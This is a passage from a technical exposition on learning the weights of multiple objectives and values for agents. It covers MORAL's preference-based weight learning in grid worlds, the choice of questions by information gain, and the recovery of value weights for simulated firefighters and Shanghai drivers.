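Anyone using the Pac-Man orchestrator has to choose λ, the relative weight of the norm and the score. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learn weights of this kind in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) by showing a judge two trajectories at a time and asking which is better. Peschl's master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), describes the method and its experiments at greater length.

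The method first learns a separate reward from each demonstrator's trajectories. It then trains a robot on a weighted sum of those rewards and, in most of the experiments, a task reward that the designers wrote by hand. It uses the judge's answers to adjust the weights during training. This produces a single policy for the whole sum, whereas the orchestrator switches between two policies.

### A reward for each demonstrator

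Abbeel and Ng chose the features of their driving simulator themselves, and Ziebart and colleagues did the same for their road network. Peschl and colleagues supply no such list. A neural network f assigns a number to every state and action, and they train it by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which sets two programs against each other. An imitator, with policy π, tries to behave like the demonstrator. A discriminator looks at single steps from both and estimates the probability that a step is the demonstrator's:

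D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

π(a|s) is the probability that the imitator takes action a in state s. The discriminator can improve its estimates only by changing f, so it raises f for steps that the demonstrator takes more often than the imitator and lowers f for steps that the imitator takes more often. The imitator's reward is log D - log(1 - D), which simplifies to f(s,a) - log π(a|s). This reward is higher for steps with a high f and for actions the imitator is less likely to take, which discourages it from becoming too predictable. This method fits the maximum-entropy model when nobody can list the states or the features.

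Training is complete when the discriminator can only guess, so D is one half everywhere. Setting D to one half in the formula gives f(s,a) = log π(a|s). A perfectly trained f therefore measures how typical an action is of the demonstrator. Unlike a value reward such as negative fuel consumption, it does not measure anything in the world.

Peschl tested how many demonstrations this takes, using a small grid in which the demonstrator rescues six people. The imitator learned to rescue nearly everyone with 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 demonstrations, but with only 10 or 50 the network had memorized them. With fewer demonstrations, the rewards were larger in absolute size, and they varied widely between training runs on identical demonstrations. This doesn't harm the behavior, but a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies, and Peschl notes that a λ found for one run may be useless for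 the next.

Peschl and colleagues therefore normalize each learned reward, dividing it by the absolute value of the average total its own imitator earns. Every imitator then scores about 1 or -1 on its own reward. This removes much of the accidental difference in scale. It also keeps a single answer from having too much influence, because larger totals make each answer more decisive under their model of the judge. The formula doesn't apply to the task reward, which has no imitator.

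### From answers to weights

The model of the judge is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If r(τ) is the return vector of trajectory τ, a judge with weights w prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

exp(w · r(τ₁)) / (exp(w · r(τ₁)) + exp(w · r(τ₂)))

This is the rule that described the driver's inconsistent choice between two routes, applied to answers instead of trips.

At first, all non-negative weight vectors of length one or less are equally probable. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight vector's probability by the probability that vector gave to the answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This makes the weight vectors that predicted the answer more probable relative to the others. No weight vector's probability falls to zero, so later answers can restore one that an early mistake made improbable. *A Framework for Designing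 Reward Functions*, by contrast, discards every weight vector that disagrees with an answer.

The algorithm alternates between training the robot and questioning the judge. It averages the current distribution over weights, uses those average weights to form the weighted sum, and trains the robot on that sum for a while. During training, it collects pairs of trajectories from the robot's attempts. It then shows the judge one pair, updates the distribution based on the answer, and resumes training with the new average. The designer therefore doesn't have to compute a policy for every possible weighting and then choose among them.

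### Which pair to show

Asking the judge about most pairs would waste time. For example, if one trajectory is better on every reward, the answer is predictable and hardly changes the distribution. The algorithm therefore looks for a pair on which the candidate weight vectors disagree. If the current distribution assigns probability q to an answer, receiving that answer removes 1 - q of the total probability before rescaling. A pair's score is the smaller of the removals for its two possible answers, so a high score means that either answer would remove much of the probability.

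Suppose there are only three candidate weight vectors for helping people and cleaning tiles, all equally probable: (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The table gives the probability of the answer "the first is better" under each candidate for three made-up pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory is written as the number of people helped and the number of tiles cleaned.

| Pair | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) | Score | Information gain (bits) |
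|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) or (3, 3) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |
| (6, 2) or (2, 6) | 92% | 50% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| (4, 4) or (4, 4) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The second pair is a good one to ask about. If the judge prefers (6, 2), the three candidates' probabilities change from a third each to 61%, 33% and 6%, and the average weight on helping rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

The third pair gets the same score, although its two trajectories are identical and the answer can't reveal anything. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that, in general, when questions are chosen by the probability they remove, a method known as volume removal, no question scores higher than a comparison of a trajectory with itself. They argue that the method works in practice only because computers fail to find this best-scoring question and select another. Questions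 that are nearly as bad can still be selected. Their example is a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second and asks whether its owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) repeats the criticism: the method favors questions whose answers are equally likely, however hard the questions are to answer.

To fix this, Bıyık and colleagues score a question by its information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it had the person's weights. For the identical pair, the two are equal, so the gain is zero. For (6, 2) against (2, 6), the uncertainty is 1 bit, as for a coin toss, and having the weights would reduce it to 0.61 bits. The gain is therefore 0.39 bits, so the question is worth asking. This score takes about as much computation as the old one.

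MORAL keeps the older rule. It is partly protected because it chooses only from pairs of trajectories that the robot has recently produced, which will seldom be identical, but near-ties can still score well. These did no damage in the experiments because the judge was a program that compared exact counts, but a person shown two almost equal trajectories might choose almost at random.

### How the demonstrators combine

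Peschl and colleagues also prove a theorem about the policy that results from a given set of weights. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution π is from another, p:

D(π‖p) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/p(τ))

The sum runs over all trajectories. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it is large when π often produces trajectories that p makes rare. Let pᵢ be the distribution over trajectories that the maximum-entropy model fits to demonstrator i. The theorem covers non-negative weights that sum to one and a training objective that includes the bonus for unpredictability. Under those conditions, the best policy is the one that minimizes

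w₁D(π‖p₁) + … + wₖD(π‖pₖ)

The weights thus determine how closely the robot follows each demonstrator. Peschl adds in the thesis that the distribution with the smallest possible sum is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each demonstrator's probabilities to the power of that demonstrator's weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result. Suppose one trajectory helps people, another cleans tiles and a third smashes a vase. One demonstrator produces them with probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%, and another with 10%, 89% and 1%. Equal weights give 49%, 49% and just under 2%, so the combined robot splits its time between helping and cleaning and still rarely smashes the vase.

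Peschl bases a safety argument on this. If every demonstrator makes a given set of trajectories improbable enough, the combined policy will make them improbable too, whatever the weights. He presents this as an approximate justification, not a guarantee for every environment, because it may be unclear whether the fitted probabilities are low enough.

The theorem applies less directly to the learned weights for two reasons. First, the task reward does not come from a demonstrator, so when it is included, the robot maximizes task reward while the divergences pull it toward the demonstrators. Second, the method normalizes the rewards, but the theorem is about the original rewards. A weight of 0.5 on a reward divided by 20 is a weight of 0.025 on the original reward.

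### Six people and a fire

In the Emergency experiment, a robot has 75 steps to move around a six-by-six grid where six people are lost. One corner holds a fire extinguisher, and the task reward is 0.1 for every step the robot spends there. This reward leaves out the people, so Peschl and colleagues learned a second one from 50 demonstrations, which came from a program trained only to save people. The simulated judge always preferred the trajectory that saved more people and considered time at the extinguisher only to break ties. A weighted sum can imitate this strict priority by putting enough weight on saving people.

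After 25 questions, the robot saved an average of 5.76 people and spent 40.08 steps on the fire. Peschl compared it with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. That method trains a single neural network to predict the judge's answers and uses it as the reward. With 1,000 questions and twice as much training, it saved 5.62 people and spent 12.32 steps on the fire. (All four figures are averages of three runs.)

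MORAL used 25 questions and its rival 1,000, but the comparison can't establish that MORAL is that much more efficient. MORAL started with the task reward and a reward learned from the demonstrations, so it only had to find the balance between them. The rival had to learn from the answers alone that people and the fire mattered at all. Peschl warns that the comparison should be interpreted with care for this reason, and he expects the rival to do better when norms are too complex to learn well from demonstrations. The rival could also learn about the fire only from pairs in which both trajectories saved the same number of people, because the judge ignored the fire in all other pairs, and Peschl left out the rival's usual procedure for choosing informative questions.

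Peschl and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing the robot with others trained on fixed weights, and found that MORAL ended close to the best of these. With 10 questions it already saved everyone, though it spent less time on the fire. With 5 it mostly just saved people. When 30% of the answers were random, average performance stayed about the same but the runs were less consistent.

The fixed-weight robots also show roughly what a weight means here. Peschl varied λ, in this case the weight on the fire. At about 0.2, the robot saved everyone and used its remaining time on the fire. At 0.25 or more it no longer saved everyone, and at 0.15 or less it spent much less time on the fire. The last result is odd because, if the learned reward were just a count of people saved, a robot that had saved all six would have nothing left to do, and even a tiny weight on the fire should send it to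 the extinguisher. The learned reward is probably higher for whatever the demonstrator typically did, and the demonstrator had no reason to stand by the extinguisher. Alternatively, the training algorithm may make poor use of very small rewards. In either case, the lower limit on λ comes from the learning process and not from the judge's priorities.

### Packages, people, tiles and vases

The Delivery experiment is larger. Its 16-by-16 grid has 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the robot steps on them. The robot has 50 steps, too few to finish even one of the three jobs. It earns a task reward of 1 for each package it delivers. One demonstrator helps people, the other cleans tiles, and both avoid the vases. Peschl generated 1,000 demonstrations of each from programs that earned 1 for each person helped or tile cleaned and lost 1 for each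 broken vase.

MORAL's weights in this experiment apply to the two demonstrators and the task, not to named values such as care or tidiness. This limits how much the weights can vary the importance of vases, which both demonstrators avoided. If the learned rewards matched the demonstrators' own, with weight h on the helper and c on the cleaner, then helping a person would add h to the total reward, cleaning a tile would add c, and breaking a vase would subtract h + c. As long as neither weight is negative, a vase counts at least as much as a person or a tile. A judge who thinks people matter much more than vases cannot express this through any choice of weights, because increasing the weight on the helper also increases the penalty for breaking a vase.

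This bundling is useful for safety. Peschl first left out the task reward and trained robots for ten target ratios of helping to cleaning, from 1:6 to 6:1. The number of broken vases stayed close to zero throughout, although the judge never considered vases. He then used a malicious judge that always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, and the robot still learned to avoid them. With h + c, this was to be expected, because both components penalize breaking vases. No non-negative weights make breaking one worthwhile, so the judge's answers could only shift weight between the two components.

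The same result is a warning about recovering weights. The malicious judge had a simple and perfectly consistent preference, but the method returned weights on the helper and the cleaner, as it would for any judge, and those weights give no information about what this judge wanted.

When Peschl added the task reward, robots with more weight on packages broke more vases. The task reward does not depend on vases, so once the weight on packages exceeds h + c, a robot gets more reward by breaking a vase if that lets it deliver another package.

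Peschl also compared these robots with ones trained directly on hand-written rewards for helping and cleaning. MORAL's robots traded off the two jobs nearly as well and broke far fewer vases, which were not part of the hand-written rewards.

### Did the robot hit the target?

When all three rewards were used, the targets were the ratios of packages to people to tiles that can be formed from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The judge turned each trajectory's three totals into shares and preferred the trajectory whose shares had the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target. Peschl used the same divergence to measure how well the finished robot matched the target.

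For most targets, 25 questions brought the divergence close to zero. For example, when the target was 1:2:3, one robot finished with totals of about 3, 5 and 7, which diverge from the target by about 0.004. The same totals would diverge from equal shares by about 0.055.

With more than 10 questions, choosing the pairs carefully brought the divergence down to less than half, on average, of what it was when they were picked at random. Random pairs did better when there were very few questions. Peschl suggests that this happens because the robot trains on the average of the distribution. If the right weights are equal, the first informative answers cut away one side of the distribution and move its average off center, and the robot needs more answers to bring it back.

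Peschl also tested unreliable answers, using 50 questions and a judge who picked at random with a probability of up to 30%. Since half of all random picks are right, at most about 15% of the answers were wrong. The divergence rose noticeably once a tenth of the answers were random, but it stayed below 0.045, roughly the level reached with randomly chosen questions and a perfectly reliable judge. Human error would probably affect the method more than this noise did. The random answers were equally likely on obvious and difficult questions, whereas people make most of their mistakes on close calls, which MORAL's rule can select.

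In Delivery, the preference-only baseline learned that helping and cleaning mattered but did not learn to avoid vases. Vases seldom break, so few of its comparisons involved a broken one. Its judge preferred whichever trajectory came closer to the totals MORAL had already reached, so both methods were judged against MORAL's own results.

### A judge that no weights describe

The judge in Delivery ranks trajectories only by how closely the proportions of their totals match the target. Suppose the target is equal shares and the judge compares totals of (1, 1, 1) and (5, 6, 5). The first matches the target exactly, while the second has a divergence of about 0.004. The judge therefore prefers (1, 1, 1), even though the other trajectory delivers more packages, helps more people and cleans more tiles.

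If the rewards are plain counts, no non-negative weights can produce this answer. The weighted total of (5, 6, 5) exceeds that of (1, 1, 1) by 4w₁ + 5w₂ + 4w₃, which is positive unless all the weights are zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer can only be a random error, and scaling up the weights makes that error less probable.

Yet the robots came close to their targets, because Bayes' rule shifts probability toward the weights that make an answer least unlikely, even when it is unlikely under all of them. Here, those are the weights under which (5, 6, 5) leads by the least. The second weight has the largest coefficient in the lead, so moving weight from the second objective to the others makes the lead smaller. The answer therefore reduces the weight on the one job that has more than its share. The robot then does less of that job, its totals move toward the target, and the next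 answers correct any remaining imbalance. This process can bring the robot close to the target without any record of why that target is preferred.

Peschl notes that the judge may not use a weighted sum, and he expects the method to find the weights that best fit the judge's answers. Because the true weights are unknown, he treats the divergence as only an approximate measure of how well the method recovered them. He defends the measure by pointing out that he designed the environment so that some Pareto-optimal policy achieves each target ratio exactly. Where the frontier is convex, there are weights for which that policy is best. A robot that matches the target ratio may therefore have found weights that lead to the judge's preferred behavior on these grids.

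However, those weights depend on the grids as much as on the judge. Suppose the best achievable numbers of people helped, x, and tiles cleaned, y, lie on the curve x² + y² = 100, and the judge wants them in the ratio 1:2. The point on the curve with that ratio is about (4.5, 8.9), and weights in the ratio 1:2 make it the best point. If a better mop then makes cleaning twice as easy, the curve becomes x² + (y/2)² = 100. The judge still wants 1:2, which is now at about (7.1, 14.1), but the weights that make this point the best are 2:1. A robot that kept the old weights would help about 2.4 people and clean 19.4 tiles, a ratio of 1:8.

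A judge who used weights of 1:2 would be very happy with that robot. On the original grids the two judges want the same behavior, so an observer can't tell them apart from a good fit there. The observer could separate them by asking about a pair like (1, 1, 1) and (5, 6, 5), or by changing how hard the jobs are and seeing whether the same weights still fit, but the experiments do neither. Delivery does show that a small number of comparisons can steer a robot to a chosen balance of results, which is useful if the robot will stay in the environment where it trained.

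### Answers from people

In both experiments, the demonstrators and the judge were programs. Peschl calls the synthetic judge one of the main weaknesses of his work. He expects human judges to be less decisive and much noisier, and he calls for further research with human experts.

Some later work uses comparisons in problems with several objectives to learn the rewards instead of the weights. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge a weight vector with each pair of trajectories and ask which trajectory is better under those weights. They learn the rewards from the answers, then use them to train a policy that can follow any weights it is given. Their method suits a designer who can describe priorities but can't write down the rewards. It can't be used to learn a person's weights, because it needs them as an input.

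Bıyık and colleagues did learn weights from real people, although their features described robot movements rather than ethical values. They recruited 15 participants for two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which method had chosen each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants could not tell apart.

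The researchers then computed the best trajectory for each of the two sets of learned weights and showed both to the participant. They did this only in the simulations, because planning for the real arm would have taken too much computation. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory computed from the weights learned with information gain. As with the Pittsburgh cab drivers, nobody could check the learned weights against the true ones. In separate tests with simulated people, whose true weights were known, choosing questions by information gain also brought the learned weights close to the true ones in fewer questions.

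Before the questions began, Bıyık and colleagues also asked each participant to rank the features in plain language, to make the participants' preferences more consistent. A person who has just ranked speed above smoothness may answer more like someone with fixed weights. Greater consistency helps when comparing two ways of choosing questions, but it makes the answers weaker evidence that people have fixed weights in ordinary life.

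Bıyık and colleagues offer two further changes that would help a human judge. One is an "About Equal" answer, which reduced wrong answers in their simulations. The other is to have the robot stop asking when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to justify the burden of asking it, such as the time it takes to answer. MORAL fixes the number of questions in advance and forces a choice every time, so a judge who finds two trajectories equally good must still pick one, and the algorithm counts that choice as a preference.

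## Simulated firefighters: recovering weights on professionalism and proximity

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer weights on named values from behavior alone, whereas MORAL puts weights on demonstrators and learns them by asking questions. In one of their tests, simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, such as having the right equipment before trying to contain a fire. Proximity means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. The researchers set each firefighter's weights, so they could compare the recovered weights with the true ones.

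### Three assumptions

They assume that a trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of a value reward over its steps, so four evacuations under the same conditions count for four times as much proximity as one. Some values, such as fairness, do not fit this assumption easily. Whether a firefighter has treated two floors fairly depends on how the rescues were divided over the whole trajectory, so no single step can be rewarded for fairness unless the state includes a count of rescues on each floor.

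The other two assumptions are the same as for the driver. A person ranks trajectories by a weighted sum of these alignments, with no negative weights, and acts to maximize that sum, using other considerations only to break ties.

### Learning what the values mean

The method needs the value rewards before it can look for weights. It learns them one value at a time from pairs of trajectories, τ and τ′, for which an expert states how much better one is than the other on that value. The statement takes the form of a grade y between 0 and 1:

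y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

Here A(τ) is the trajectory's alignment with the value. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but y now measures the size of a difference instead of the probability of an answer. A grade of 0.5 means the two trajectories are equally aligned, 0.73 means τ's alignment is higher by 1, and 0.88 means it is higher by 2. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to each state and action so that the rewards reproduce the grades.

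The comparisons need grades because plain answers of "better" or "worse" would establish that the highway is cleaner than the city route but not by how much, and the driver's choice depended on the size of that difference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network reproduces every grade, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, then each trajectory's learned total equals its true total plus a constant. The constant is the same for all trajectories, so it doesn't change their ranking under any weights.

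Few experts could supply grades this precise, so the researchers suggest having people rate each trajectory on a scale and putting those ratings into the formula instead. The choice of scale would then affect the weights, as the choice of fuel units did for the driver.

For the firefighters, the researchers computed the grades from the true rewards, using 10,000 pairs for each value. They then combined the true and the learned rewards with the same weights and compared how each ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. The rankings agreed at least 98.7% of the time for each of six weightings.

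### From a record of visits to a pair of weights

With the value rewards in hand, the method fits the weights by maximum entropy. It uses a version that Wulfmeier and colleagues developed in 2015 for rewards computed by neural networks. Here the only thing left to learn is one weight per value, so the fit is nearly the same as the one Ziebart and colleagues made for cab drivers. It goes as follows:

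1. Count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Call this μ(s,a).
2. Start with arbitrary weights between 0 and 1, and use them to combine the value rewards into a single reward.
3. Compute the probabilistic policy for that reward. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the total reward expected from taking it and carrying on from there.
4. Compute how often this policy would take each action in each state. Call this μ̂(s,a).
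5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of counts, and return to step 3.

The adjustment for the weight on value i is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η Σ (μ(s,a) - μ̂(s,a)) Rᵢ(s,a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, and η sets the step size. If the demonstrator takes an action more often than the model does, the weights rise on the values the action promotes and fall on those it harms. Wulfmeier's version counted only visits to states. This one also counts actions because the value rewards depend on what a firefighter does, and two firefighters in the same room may act differently.

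The method compares thousands of counts, but the adjustment still depends on the difference between two return vectors, as in the example of the driver with two routes.

One decision is enough to show a step of the fit. Suppose the fire is moderate, people are inside, the equipment is ready and the firefighter knows little about the building. The table gives the value rewards that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues specify for this situation. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that this is the last action, so only its immediate rewards count. The demonstrator has weights of 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity, and the fit starts from 0.5 on each.

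| Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Demonstrator's frequency | Model's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | 0.6 | 1.0 | 24.3% | 30.7% |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.6 | 0.5 | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| Prepare equipment | -1.0 | -1.0 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Update knowledge | 1.0 | -0.5 | 24.8% | 17.7% |

The demonstrator evacuates less often than the model and updates knowledge more often. Multiplying each difference in frequency by the action's rewards and summing gives a gap of 0.040 on professionalism and -0.100 on proximity. With η = 1, both weights move in the right direction, to (0.54, 0.40), and repeating the step brings them to (0.8, 0.2). The frequencies of five actions can determine both weights, which the single frequency from two routes could not.

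In the full problem, an action can also change what later actions score. Preparing equipment that isn't ready scores 0.5 for professionalism and raises the professionalism score of later aggressive suppression from 0.3 to 0.6. Evacuating during a big fire with neither equipment nor knowledge injures the firefighter, and an action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores -1 on both values.

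### Six firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted their simulated building from work by Osman, Rodríguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir on training firefighters. It has 400 states and five possible actions. The states record the intensity of the fire, how many people are inside, whether the equipment is ready, and the firefighter's knowledge and health. (These figures come from the published article and agree with its list of features. The accepted manuscript gives 1,200 states and seven actions.) Each firefighter looks 50 actions ahead. The researchers tested six weightings and repeated each experiment ten times.

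Given the true value rewards, the method recovered every weight to three decimal places. The table shows the results of a harder test, in which the method used the value rewards it had learned. The totals are averages over 1,000 trajectories sampled from each demonstrator.

| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Recovered weights | Professionalism total | Proximity total | Random pairs ranked correctly |
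|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0, 1.0) | (0.001, 1.000) | 4.25 | 3.50 | 99.2% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.201, 0.800) | 4.38 | 3.40 | 99.5% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.401, 0.601) | 4.53 | 3.28 | 99.3% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.601, 0.401) | 4.64 | 3.15 | 99.6% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.800, 0.201) | 4.79 | 3.06 | 99.4% |
| (1.0, 0.0) | (1.000, 0.002) | 4.91 | 2.92 | 99.4% |

No weight is off by more than 0.002. The small errors in the learned rewards had little effect on the weights, probably because many of them cancel when the method adds up the totals.

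The last column shows how often the recovered weights and learned rewards ranked two random trajectories the same way as the demonstrator's own weights and rewards, with differences of up to 0.04 counted as ties. The results are good, given that the method learned only from the demonstrators' behavior and they would rarely produce such trajectories. But ranking accuracy is weaker evidence that the weights are right than a direct comparison of the weights, because any weights rank a pair correctly when one trajectory is much better on both values. On the road network in the same article, weights that were off by as much as 0.22 still ranked 95% of pairs correctly.

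The researchers also report that the demonstrator's and the model's visit counts differed by less than 0.005 on average. This is less strict than it sounds, because 50 actions spread over 2,000 combinations of state and action average only 0.025 visits per combination. A difference of 0.005 would be a fifth of that.

### Why the weights came back so exactly

These weights are far more accurate than any of the earlier ones. In the Pac-Man experiment, the recovered penalty for eating a ghost was about four times too large. Much of the improvement comes from how the researchers set up the test.

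The researchers computed the simulated firefighters' policies with the same procedure that the method uses in step 3, so at the true weights the model's behavior matches the demonstrator's perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover weights from behavior generated by its own model. A method that failed this test could not be expected to work elsewhere, but passing it doesn't show how well the method works for someone who acts for other reasons.

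A real firefighter, for example, has orders. Suppose a department requires its crews to update their knowledge before doing anything else, and a firefighter who cares mostly about proximity obeys. She would update her knowledge every time in the single decision above. Fitting the model to her choices would keep raising her estimated weight on professionalism and lowering her estimated weight on proximity, because no finite weights make the model choose one action 100% of the time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the model can account for norms through their consequences. Breaking a rule may lead to one state if somebody notices and punishes it, and to another if nobody does. The observer would then have to know about the order and the punishment, and would still misread a firefighter who obeys out of habit.

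### What inconsistent choices add

The firefighters also chose probabilistically, although the researchers assume that people maximize. The researchers say probabilistic choice better captures the uncertainty of the situation. It also makes the weights much easier to recover, as the driver's lapses did. The next table compares a firefighter who always picks the best action with one who chooses by exponentials, using the same single decision.

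| Weight on professionalism | Best action | Chance of evacuating | Chance of updating knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Evacuate | 41% | 9% |
| 0.2 | Evacuate | 37% | 12% |
| 0.4 | Evacuate | 33% | 16% |
| 0.6 | Evacuate | 29% | 20% |
| 0.8 | Update knowledge | 24% | 25% |
| 1.0 | Update knowledge | 20% | 30% |

Four of the six strict firefighters behave identically, while the probabilistic ones all behave differently. An observer could conclude only that those four place a weight below about 0.79 on professionalism. Watching strict firefighters in other situations would narrow this range but not reveal the exact weight, as with the extra roads for the driver. In a severe fire, for example, with everything else the same, they would stop evacuating at a weight of about 0.56.

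Trained firefighters are presumably more consistent than these simulated ones, who about one time in twenty prepare equipment that is already prepared. The method's update does not force the weights to sum to one, so greater consistency makes both weights larger without changing their ratio. But with much greater consistency, firefighters with different weight ratios behave almost identically. At thirty times the original weights, firefighters who started from (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) would both evacuate more than 99.9% of the time, so no realistic record of this decision would be enough to distinguish them.

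### Exact policies instead of recorded behavior

In step 1, an observer would normally count what the demonstrator did in a set of recorded trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had the firefighters' policies, so they calculated the expected counts directly. This was in effect an infinitely long record, with no sampling error. They acknowledge this and note that a real-world observer would have to estimate the counts from examples.

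The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. The average professionalism total over 1,000 sampled trajectories typically varied by about 0.04 between repetitions. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raises that total by only 0.66, from 4.25 to 4.91, so an error of 0.04 in the total corresponds to an error of about 0.06 in the weight. That is thirty times the largest error in the test. With 100 trajectories, the error in the weight would be about 0.19, and the observer could easily confuse neighboring firefighters in the table. The real errors would be somewhat smaller, because the proximity total also carries information. Collecting even 100 trajectories from one person would be difficult, since each can contain up to 50 decisions made during a fire.

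### Values that pull apart, in a world the observer knows

The weights are also easier to recover in this simulation because professionalism and proximity often conflict. Updating knowledge scores the maximum for professionalism but loses half a point for proximity, so changing the weights changes what the firefighters do. On the road network, saving fuel and saving time tend to go together, and the method reproduced the routes without always recovering the weights.

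The observer also knows the state of the building at every step and the outcome of each action. If a real firefighter turned back because she thought the fire was worse than it was, the method would count her mistake as caution and raise its estimate of her weight on professionalism.

The same could happen with a mistake in the value rewards. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that evacuating may be unprofessional when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. But their formula for the professionalism of evacuating is 1 - 0.2 × fire intensity - 0.1 × knowledge, where knowledge is 0 if poor and 1 if good. As written, this gives a firefighter slightly less credit for evacuating a building she knows well. The mistake doesn't affect the test, because the demonstrators act on the same formula that the observer uses or learns from. But real firefighters would presumably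 follow the description and evacuate more readily when they knew the building, which the method would count as evidence that they value professionalism less.

### Limitations and origins

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results would hold on real data. They expect the graded comparisons to be the bottleneck, because these require human experts, and conjecture that records of behavior will be relatively easy to obtain. That is plausible for drivers, whose cars can log every turn, but less so for firefighters, since a usable record would have to include the fire's intensity, the number of people inside and what the firefighter knew before each action.

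They also acknowledge that their method does not cover people who put needs or goals ahead of values. A fixed set of records cannot capture values that change over time, and some of the data may be sensitive enough to require privacy guarantees. A neural network could replace the weighted sum and represent more complicated preferences, but they warn that this would make the model much harder to interpret. They would rather explore weights that vary with the context.

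The approach grew out of the group's earlier conference paper, *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposed a framework for learning values that did not depend on any particular learning technique. The 2026 article revises the framework and uses inverse reinforcement learning only for the weights because, according to the article, behavior is a poor guide to the value rewards. If someone pursuing a single value always picks action a over b and c, an observer learns nothing about how b compares with c. But a person with several values may well have to choose between b and c, so the method uses graded comparisons to learn the value rewards instead.

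The road network also comes from the 2025 paper. Its map covers part of Shanghai and is taken from Zhao and Liang's *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose the firefighters as a test where the value rewards are hard to learn, and the road network as one where the weights are hard to recover.

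## Drivers in Shanghai: the same routes from different weights

The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly, helped by values that often conflict and choices that involved some chance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also tested it without these advantages, on simulated drivers who value sustainability, efficiency and comfort. These drivers always take the best route for their weights, and sustainability and efficiency usually favor the same roads.

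The drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, which has 714 road segments. At the end of each segment the driver chooses the next one, until she reaches a fixed destination. Every segment has a cost in fuel, discomfort and time, and the value rewards are these costs with a minus sign. The researchers calculated each cost by multiplying the segment's length by a rate for its type of road:

| Type of road | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
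|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

They assume that faster roads are less comfortable, so comfort usually pulls against the other two values.

### The right routes, the wrong weights

The researchers created ten drivers and fitted weights to each with the method they had used for the firefighters. In every run, the learned policy used each segment exactly as often as the driver did, so it takes the same routes from every starting point, apart from ties. The recovered weights were less accurate. The table lists each set of weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency, with the recovered weights averaged over ten runs.

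| True weights | Recovered weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.286, 0.667, 0.047) | 99.6% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |
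| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | (0.615, 0.007, 0.377) | 98.6% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The worst result is for the driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), who gives no weight to fuel. Her recovered weights imply that she would accept up to 0.33 units of extra time to save one unit of fuel, but she would actually accept none. They also misrank one in twenty random pairs of trips, the highest error rate in the table.

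Nine of the ten drivers have at least one weight of zero. The researchers assume that weights cannot be negative, so any error in estimating a zero weight makes a driver appear to care about something she ignores.

### Why fuel and time are hard to separate

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to correlated values. Cars burn less fuel on faster roads, so the same segments tend to be good for both sustainability and efficiency. Some weight can then move from one value to the other without changing any route.

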